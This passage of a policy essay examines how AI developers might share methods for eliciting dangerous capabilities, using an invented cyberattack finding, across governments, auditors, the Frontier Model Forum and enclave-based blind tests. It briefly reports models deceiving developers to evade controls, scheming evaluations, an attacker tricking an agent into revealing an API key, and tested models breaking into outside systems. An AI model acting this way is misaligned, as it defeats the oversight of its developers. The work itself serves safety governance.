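California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

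A threshold finding is not in itself a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition covers events such as a catastrophe, or a model that, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer might mention the finding in a quarterly summary, but the law does not require it to explain the method.

The EU asks for more detail in its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put the model on the European market, or up to 15 working days later if they send an interim report first. The full report must explain how the developer ran and scored its tests and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five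 random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

The table applies O'Brien and colleagues' proposal and the EU code to the six layers of the invented cyberattack finding.

| Layer | O'Brien and colleagues' report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | Included | Included |
| Area | Included | Included |
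| Score | Included | Included, with comparisons between test settings |
| Computing budget | Training compute only | Probably included, as part of the elicitation |
| Scaffolding design | Unclear | Included, at least in outline |
| Fine-tuning recipe | Left out | Included if the testers used it, in unspecified detail |

An American developer may therefore have to describe its elicitation methods to officials in Brussels, even though it has no such duty in Washington. But the EU report could arrive too late for a coordinated pause, because it is due around the model's release and the developer may discover the capability months earlier. A developer that keeps the model off the European market because of the danger may not have to file a report. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

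### What the American and British governments receive

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary, and the government cannot use it to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

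The process covers cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies develop classified tests, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government can then examine the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

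The White House finalised the testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell whether developers are asked for their own elicitation methods or only for access to the model.

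Officials with access to a model but not the developer's method can look for dangerous capabilities themselves, but they may miss one that the developer found with a better method. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI both test models under agreements with developers. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for US government review and the White House was urging Meta to join them.

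The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, added little to these channels. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the terms listed in the article requires a company to tell the government about a dangerous capability.

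Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Such a board could receive threshold findings if it had the staff and security to handle them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes much further. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of training on request, which would give the department nearly everything a rival would want.

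Some developers have also promised to inform governments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed that if they could not publish detailed information, they would share it with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Under its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The company may share details of the evaluation's design. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. None of these promises requires a developer to hand over the full method.

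### Testing a rival without explaining the method

In the earlier example, a rival's testers scored their model at 35% on the cyberattack tasks, although it could reach 60% with the sender's scaffold. If the sender gave its full method to the government, government testers could run the scaffold on the rival's model and tell the company that it had crossed the 50% threshold.

The earlier calculation assumed a 40% chance that the rival's model had the capability and a 50% chance that the rival's own tests would miss it. Under those assumptions, sharing the method with the rival cut the chance of an unwitting release by 16 percentage points. Government testers know the rival's model less well than its own engineers do. If they would miss the capability 20% of the time even with the method, sharing it only with the government would cut the chance by 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 12 points. That is three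 quarters of the safety benefit, without giving the rival the method. If the government could test only half of the rivals' models before release, the benefit would fall to 6 points.

The 20% figure is invented and may be optimistic. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that testers cannot always transfer an evaluation from one company's model to another's, and UK AISI has found the same problem with elicitation methods. The government's testers would need time and skill to adapt the method, and a low score could still mean they had failed to do so.

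A government would also have to hide the method from the company it was testing. If the company runs the model on its own servers, its engineers could read the testers' prompts and see how the scaffold works. The government could ask the company not to keep records, or it could run a copy of the model on secure government computers. Fine-tuning would be harder to hide, because a company that did the training itself would see the training data.

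The government also needs a way to make the company stop. Neither SB 53 nor the June executive order lets officials impose a pause. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer that does not comply. Those powers concern the European market, so a developer could keep training the model and using it elsewhere.

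A company is also likely to challenge a costly order that comes with no explanation. It might ask a court to review the evidence, and the judge or the company's lawyers might then have to see the method. Even if the company accepts the order, it learns that some method draws more ability out of its model than its own tests did, and it can start looking for that method.

Fixing the problem would also take longer. The company would have to show that its safeguards work against a method it has never seen, so officials would need to repeat the tests after each attempted fix. If a test takes two weeks and the company needs four attempts, the testing alone adds eight weeks to the pause.

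### The staff a government would need

O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a coordinator would need $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff ($400,000 each). They expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

An office of 15 people could sort reports and send them to the right agency, but it could not repeat much of the testing. If each person works 48 weeks a year, the office has 720 person-weeks, or about seven weeks per report if it receives 100 reports and less than four days if it receives 1,000. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about 11 weeks. The office could complete about 26 projects of that size a year if it did nothing else.

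Other agencies would do some of the technical work, and they know more about some dangers than others. Governments have specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, as well as classified information that developers lack. But many of the people who best understand how to automate AI research work at AI companies, so a government would have the most trouble judging methods for eliciting that capability, which are also the methods that could give a rival the most lasting lead.

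Nobody outside the agencies could easily catch their mistakes. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this leaves no outside expert to correct an error. It suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres already work with the agencies and do not depend on AI developers for money. An independent check would be even more valuable if the government could order a pause and keep its reasons secret.

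### Leaks and misuse inside government

Governments have lost control of dangerous methods before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. The agency had reportedly used the underlying flaw for years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody might have stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March, but many users had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals.

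EternalBlue also shows why an agency might keep a dangerous method for its own use. The NSA defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, and a better way to elicit cyberattack skills from an AI model would help with both. An agency that secretly starts using a method has a reason to delay warning the companies and hospitals that the same method could harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the US government credibly signal to other countries that it does not intend to weaponize a reported capability. Those countries would be hard to convince while the method remained classified.

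Officials might also favour particular companies. The government buys AI systems from some of the developers whose models it tests, and a contractor could benefit from a rival's method. According to The Straits Times, AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. A competitor ordered to pause without explanation might well suspect favouritism, though the donations do not show that officials have favoured anyone.

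Companies that do not trust officials are likely to tell them less. Anthropic, for instance, would not give a parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's report. O'Brien and colleagues list several deterrents to reporting, including the fear of leaks and the risk of prosecution if a test reveals classified nuclear information. They propose exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and signing agreements that limit how agencies may use a report and require them to tell the coordinator immediately about any breach. Prompt notice would help a developer find out about a leak, but a rival would still know whatever it had learned from it.

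Officials could reduce the risk by not taking a copy of the method. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government might place auditors inside frontier companies to oversee their tests. An auditor could study the method on the developer's computers and report only whether the finding was sound. This would verify the developer's claim, but officials would still have to take the method to another company to test a rival's model.

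### Sharing between national institutes

If a rival is in an allied country, that country's AI institute could test the rival's model, but the institute that has the method would have to share it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the British and American institutes should pass to an international network of such bodies. The American institute has since become CAISI.

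Thurnherr argues that information about safety is hard to separate from information about capabilities. An institute needs to know how to elicit a dangerous capability to test for it, but a leak of that knowledge could help others misuse existing models or build more dangerous ones. Even test results could show a competitor which lines of research are promising. Work that makes AI systems safer often also makes them more reliable and therefore more useful.

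She sorts information by whether it could contain capability research or company secrets, and whether a leak could increase risks to national security. Her three categories are:

- "No brainers", which institutes should share by default, such as general standards for evaluation.
- A "gray area", which calls for a decision in each case. Detailed evaluation methods, including ways to elicit dangerous capabilities, belong here.
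- "High trust" information, which institutes should not share with the whole network by default but might share with a close ally. Test results from before a model's release belong here until the developer releases it.

A threshold finding about an unreleased model combines a detailed method with early results, so the stricter "high trust" rule should apply to the whole record. The British and American institutes could then share it with each other but would normally withhold it from the other members.

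The chance of a leak rises quickly as more institutes receive the method. If each of n institutes independently has a probability p of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, the chance is about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten, the number of founding members in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

A leak would also damage the institutes' relations with companies. Thurnherr points out that developers might withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, unless the law requires them to provide it. An institute that depends on voluntary access might lose more from one careless exchange than it could gain from an ally's help.

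### Rivals in countries that do not cooperate

O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States because most developers of advanced AI were there, and left reporting systems in Britain and China to later research. The American government has no direct way to make a Chinese developer submit a model or stop training one. If it paused American developers for six months over a finding about cyber capabilities, some Chinese competitors might fully catch up in that time.

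American officials can test some Chinese models without permission because the developers let anyone download them. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, for example. If the testers found a dangerous capability in such a model, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. Testing a Chinese model before release would require help from the developer or the Chinese government.

The United States could warn the Chinese government that a capability exists without sharing the method for eliciting it. Chinese testers might then miss the capability in their own country's models, or suspect that the warning was a trick to slow China down. Sharing the method would let them test properly, but the Chinese government might pass it to developers or use it for espionage. The US government would have the same temptations if China shared a method with it.

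Such an exchange looks unlikely for now. In early October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues list other measures a government can take alone, such as gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects, tightening export controls and strengthening the systems a dangerous model might attack. These can slow a foreign developer or limit the damage, but they do not help the developer find the danger in its own model before release.

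## Can rivals use the method for safety testing without using it to compete?

A private evaluator that already works with several developers could try one company's method on another company's model, just as a government could. Alternatively, rivals could receive the method and promise to use it only for safety, or run it on their own models inside a sealed computing environment that hides it from them. Developers have tried parts of all these arrangements, but no published trial seems to have involved transferring one company's method for eliciting a dangerous capability to another company.

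### One evaluator for several developers

In one version of coordinated pausing, a single "mutual auditor" tests the frontier models of every developer that signs an agreement with it. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and the auditor notifies the other developers, who pause too. Nobody resumes until the auditor gives permission.

Alaga and Schuett consider this version particularly promising. They expect one auditor to test more consistently than several companies would, and with less bias than a company testing its own product. Because the auditor has access to the models, it can also partly check whether the companies are pausing. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, letting developers inspect each other's work was much less popular, although more respondents favoured it than opposed it.

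Their auditor writes its own tests, with suggestions from the developers. To act on a developer's finding, the auditor would also need permission to study that developer's method and use it elsewhere. In the hypothetical cyberattack finding, the auditor would learn the scaffold at the first company and run it on the rival's model, raising the score from 35% to 60% as the government testers did. The auditor would not share the scaffold design or the fine-tuning recipe with the rival.

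An auditor that regularly tests the rival's models should find it easier to adapt the method than officials seeing a model for the first time. If the auditor missed the capability 15% of the time, its testing would cut the chance of an unwitting release by 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.15), or 14 percentage points, compared with 12 for government testing and 16 for giving the rival the method. But the auditor's advantage would shrink if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning, because the auditor would need the rival's training software as well as its model.

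METR is probably the closest thing to a mutual auditor today. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. For its risk report on all of these except Amazon, METR tested the companies' models and reviewed non-public information about capabilities and controls, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Competitors are evidently willing to let one organisation see some of their secrets at the same time. But METR was assessing the risk of losing control of AI agents, which did not require using one company's secrets on another's model.

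MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal by the evaluator Apollo Research for outsiders to look for scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals. Apollo argues that one evaluator can use its expertise in detecting scheming at several companies because that expertise has little to do with what sets their products apart. Elicitation methods are much more relevant to how products differ, so companies are likely to guard them more closely.

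An evaluator's confidentiality rules can also conflict with mutual auditing, which would require the auditor to move a method between companies on purpose. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, and METR makes a secret copy of its agent code for each evaluation. These rules are supposed to keep what METR learns at one company from reaching another. A mutual auditor could limit the work to a few people who deal with both companies, but they would know a great deal about two competitors.

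### Power and conflicts of interest

A pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars, so Alaga and Schuett expect developers to hesitate before giving a single auditor this much power, especially where its decisions involve judgement. If the auditor adapted the method badly, it might also clear several dangerous models at once.

Using several auditors would give developers more choice and might uncover more kinds of danger. However, the auditors would have to agree on a threshold, and more people would learn the method.

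An auditor's employees may later work for a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, recommends a cooling-off period before such moves, along with public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. To protect a method, the cooling-off period should last about as long as T, the time rivals would need to find the method themselves. That might be four months for a scaffold, but years for a biology method that nobody else is looking for.

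Brundage heads AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing AI companies that takes no cash from frontier developers. According to MINT Research, he has suggested paying for audits from a common industry fund, or letting companies pay for an auditor but not choose it. Either arrangement would make it harder for a developer to reward an auditor for lenient results.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The developer may forbid auditors to take notes or make copies and require them to read the material on its premises. These restrictions would help keep a method secret, but they would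 also stop an auditor from using it on another company's model. State officials might not see the method either, since the law gives no state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The evaluator's own security

Thieves would have good reason to attack an auditor that held several developers' methods. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year.

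In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's app silently turned off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal the key that METR used to access an AI company's public models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in free credits that the company had given METR. The extra traffic did not stand out because METR's evaluations often involve heavy use, and the key had no spending limit.

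In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, launched a sustained attack on METR. They tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public website. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had also probed that part of the site, but METR saw no sign that they discovered the flaw.

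METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

The May mistake is more worrying for sharing methods because a test transcript can show the prompts, tools and retries that produced the result. A competitor with a few hundred transcripts might be able to rebuild much of the scaffold. METR treats the outputs of private models as less sensitive than company secrets such as training processes, but an auditor using one company's method on another's model should probably give those transcripts its highest level of protection.

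A shared tester can also cause trouble for several clients. According to Willison (2026), the security company Irregular was involved in incidents disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models being tested broke into outside systems.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers could instead give each other the method and restrict what the recipient may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement of this type. All Forum members signed it, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025). The six companies sharing information so far are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

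The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as prompts that bypass them.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, including information about who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy.

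A member could therefore report the hypothetical cyberattack finding under the third category. The examples do not include automated AI research, although a shared method could give a rival the most lasting lead there.

The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive and describes each as related to safety or security. Members may use the information to detect threats, develop models safely, prepare for incidents, evaluate models, improve safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse and find weaknesses in their own systems.

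A rival that received the method would mainly need the permission to evaluate models. Two other permitted uses are close to ordinary product development. "Safe development" includes generating artificial training examples to fix known safety gaps, and "safety research" includes work that makes independent capability tests possible. The table shows how the terms apply to the method details in the invented finding.

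| Layer | Use that the terms seem to allow | Similar use in a product |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Letting the model work for as long in safety tests | Selling agents with larger budgets |
| Scaffolding design | Testing the model at full strength | Building the same retry rules into a coding assistant |
| Fine-tuning recipe | Training a separate copy of the model for tests | Training the next product on the same examples |

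In each row, the engineers would do nearly the same work for both purposes, so a rule about purpose is harder to enforce than a rule about who may open a file.

### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of prompts that bypass safeguards, and improved safety procedures. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad ends. In May, the Forum said the first year had brought concrete safety and security improvements across member companies.

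These accounts contain no figures. Outsiders cannot tell how often members share information, whether anyone has reported crossing a capability threshold, or whether a recipient has ever broken the rules on use. The examples of successful sharing are mostly about protecting models from attack, so they provide little evidence about whether a member would share a valuable elicitation method.

Members also share information when it helps their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on their outputs. All three gain from stopping this. By contrast, a company that shared information after a threshold finding would give an advantage to its closest competitors.

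The Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Cotra reports that companies find it very difficult to share detailed evidence in private, which suggests that the agreement has not removed this fear.

### Catching a company that breaks the rules

Suppose a rival receives the scaffold for safety testing, and two months later its coding assistant starts working in a similar way. The rival's safety team may have passed on the design, or its product team may have had the same idea independently.

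How suspicious this looks depends on how hard the method is to find. Assume there was a 20% chance beforehand that the rival would misuse the scaffold, and that misuse would show up in a product within two months 80% of the time. If an honest company takes four months on average to find the method, and is equally likely to find it at any moment, the chance that it does so within two months is 1 − exp(−2/4), or 39%. The chance that the rival cheated is then:

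(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.39) = 34%

An arbitrator should not punish a company on evidence that weak. If discovering the method independently took 24 months on average, the chance of doing so within two months would be only 8%, and the probability that the company cheated would rise to 71%. Limits on use are therefore easier to enforce for an obscure fine-tuning recipe than for a scaffold that many engineers might soon invent. A company also gains less from misusing a method that is easy to discover.

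Competitors would seldom see enough of each other's products to notice the similarity. An outside auditor could look for better evidence inside the rival, such as records of who opened the file or code that matches the sender's. The sender could also put distinctive, harmless examples into its fine-tuning data, and the auditor could search for them in the rival's later training data. This would catch a team that copied the data, but not an engineer who remembered the idea and wrote new examples.

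If misuse is unlikely to be detected, the penalty must be large to deter it. For example, if misusing a method is worth $500 million to a company and the company has a 30% chance of having to pay the penalty, the penalty must exceed about $1.7 billion to make misuse unprofitable.

### Walled-off teams

A recipient can make misuse less likely by giving the method only to a small team that does no product work. It could follow the example of METR's internal rules, which keep separate copies of the code and limit access to the people who need it. The team could run the scaffold on the company's model and tell managers only whether the result was above the threshold.

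Keeping safety testing separate from product work would be hardest for fine-tuning. The people who know best how to train a company's model usually work on its products, and a test without their help might be too weak. OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss, for example, used the company's own best training methods. Small developers may not have enough specialists for two separate teams.

Sharing the result can also make the wall between the safety team and product teams harder to maintain. A manager who hears that a secret scaffold raised the score from 35% to 60% has a strong reason to ask how it works. Reporting only that the score is "above the threshold" helps, but the safety team will need to explain more when engineers start building safeguards. Anyone who leaves the safety team for product work should first wait until the method has lost most of its value, as with an auditor's cooling-off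 period.

### Delayed release

The sender could give its rivals the notice immediately and the method some months later. In the earlier worked example, a rival that would have found the method on its own after four months could save at most three months by receiving it.

A one-month delay would not reduce that maximum, because the rival would still be three months from finding the method. It would only shorten the period during which the rival is ahead. A two-month delay would cut the maximum saving to two months, and a four-month delay to zero. If the notice helped the rival find the method in two and a half months, the sender could release the details then without giving the rival any further advantage.

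This assumes that the rival keeps looking. If it pauses all related research, the time spent paused does not count toward the four months. The delay also leaves the rival without the method when it may need it most. A company planning to release a model in six weeks cannot use details that arrive in four months to test the model before release.

The sender could instead release the layers at different times. For the invented finding, it could send the computing budget with the notice, since that is hardly worth hiding, and the scaffold design a few months later. An auditor could keep the fine-tuning recipe until rivals have found something similar. Giving the auditor the full record on the first day would also stop the sender from changing its story later.

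### Sharing safeguards

A developer may be able to help its rivals protect their models without explaining how it elicited the capability. In the invented example, it could share a filter that recognises requests for help with a cyberattack, or the tasks on which its model scored 70%. The Forum's guidance and test data are early examples, and the Forum plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish.

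A filter helps when the danger comes from customers, but not if somebody steals the model and runs it without the filter, or if the company's own agents are doing dangerous work within the company. The rival also would not learn from a filter whether its model has crossed the threshold. It would not learn this from the shared tasks either, because its testers would still score 35% with their weaker scaffold.

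Test tasks can cause spillover too. Realistic hacking tasks with automatic scoring, for example, are also well suited to training a model by trial and error. The sender could reduce this risk by sharing a few examples and giving the rest only to an evaluator.

### Making a pause the price of the method

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum make coordinated pausing a condition of membership. Members would have to tell the Forum when one of their models failed its tests, and pause when they learned that another member's model had failed. The published descriptions of the 2025 agreement mention no such condition.

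The same idea could apply to a single method. A rival would receive the notice at once, but would get the method only after it had paused and an auditor had confirmed the pause. The rival could not immediately use the method in a new model, and a company that wanted to prove its model safe would have a reason to join the pause.

However, a company that distrusts the notice will probably not pause, so it will not get the evidence that might change its mind. A company between training runs would lose little by pausing, and could collect the method and use it when work resumes. The agreement should therefore also cover use after the pause. Alaga and Schuett also point out that a company bound by contract can still break the pause and pay the penalty.

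### Tests that hide the method from the company being tested

In an ordinary outside test, one side has to reveal something to the other. If the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can read them. If the developer hands over its model, the evaluator could copy it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for outside testing protect the developer's model but not the evaluator's material. One of them requires the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code, so a rival tested under that rule would see the whole scaffold.

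Two-way blind testing tries to protect both. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a system built on a secure enclave, a computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The process has five main steps:

1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a cloud service.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed on.
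3. The developer sends in its model, and the evaluator sends in its test. Each travels through an encrypted connection.
4. Both parties review the code and approve the run.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should get it, and shuts down.

Code is hard to review when it is also secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out sensitive parts, provided those parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be confident that the developer's hidden code will not leak the test, and the developer can be confident that the test will not copy the model.

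OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of public biology data as stand-ins for real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and compute. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

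The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

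AVERI alone graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. The trial showed that the process works, but because nobody published a score, it added nothing to public knowledge of the model's safety.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing cost at under 5%, based on earlier measurements of the H100 chip. A test of 1,000 attempts at $10 each would therefore cost less than $500 more. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, and they give no figure for what that cost.

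The 2026 trial also required the evaluator to trust Google, the company it was testing, more than the full design intends. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team could not easily replace, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint.

This would be a bigger problem between competitors. An enclave protects its contents as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break in. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all run cloud services and develop AI models. A developer that sent its best scaffold to Google's cloud to test a Google model would rely on a rival for part of its protection. A cloud company that competes with neither side would be a better host.

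### A blind test of the invented finding

For the invented finding, the sender would load its scaffold into the enclave, and the rival would load its model. The enclave would run the cyberattack tasks and report only whether the model completed more than half of them. The rival would learn what it needed to know about the danger without seeing the scaffold, and the sender would not see the model.

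The trial with Gemini was much simpler than this, using a small model to answer prompts on a single H100. For a scaffolded test, the tools and a simulated computer network would also have to fit inside the enclave, with no outside connection. A frontier model would need many chips, and the team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Fine-tuning inside an enclave would be even harder because the rival would have to bring in its training software. The technology could therefore probably hide a scaffold sooner than a fine-tuning recipe, although the recipe is often the most important layer to hide.

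The rival might also cheat by submitting a weakened copy of its model. The enclave can record a fingerprint of the copy it tested, but somebody still has to check that the rival later releases that version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding secure devices to AI chips. This would require new hardware, but the devices could confirm that a test used the right model and reveal only the final result to each side.

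A rival that sees only test results can still learn from them if it can repeat the test. If it submits 20 versions of its model and sees the exact score of each, it could work out which changes to the model make the hidden scaffold more effective and build those changes into a product. Reporting only whether a score is above or below a threshold, and limiting the number of runs, would make this much harder. But a company fixing a dangerous model needs to retest it after each attempt, so the limit would have to allow those retests.
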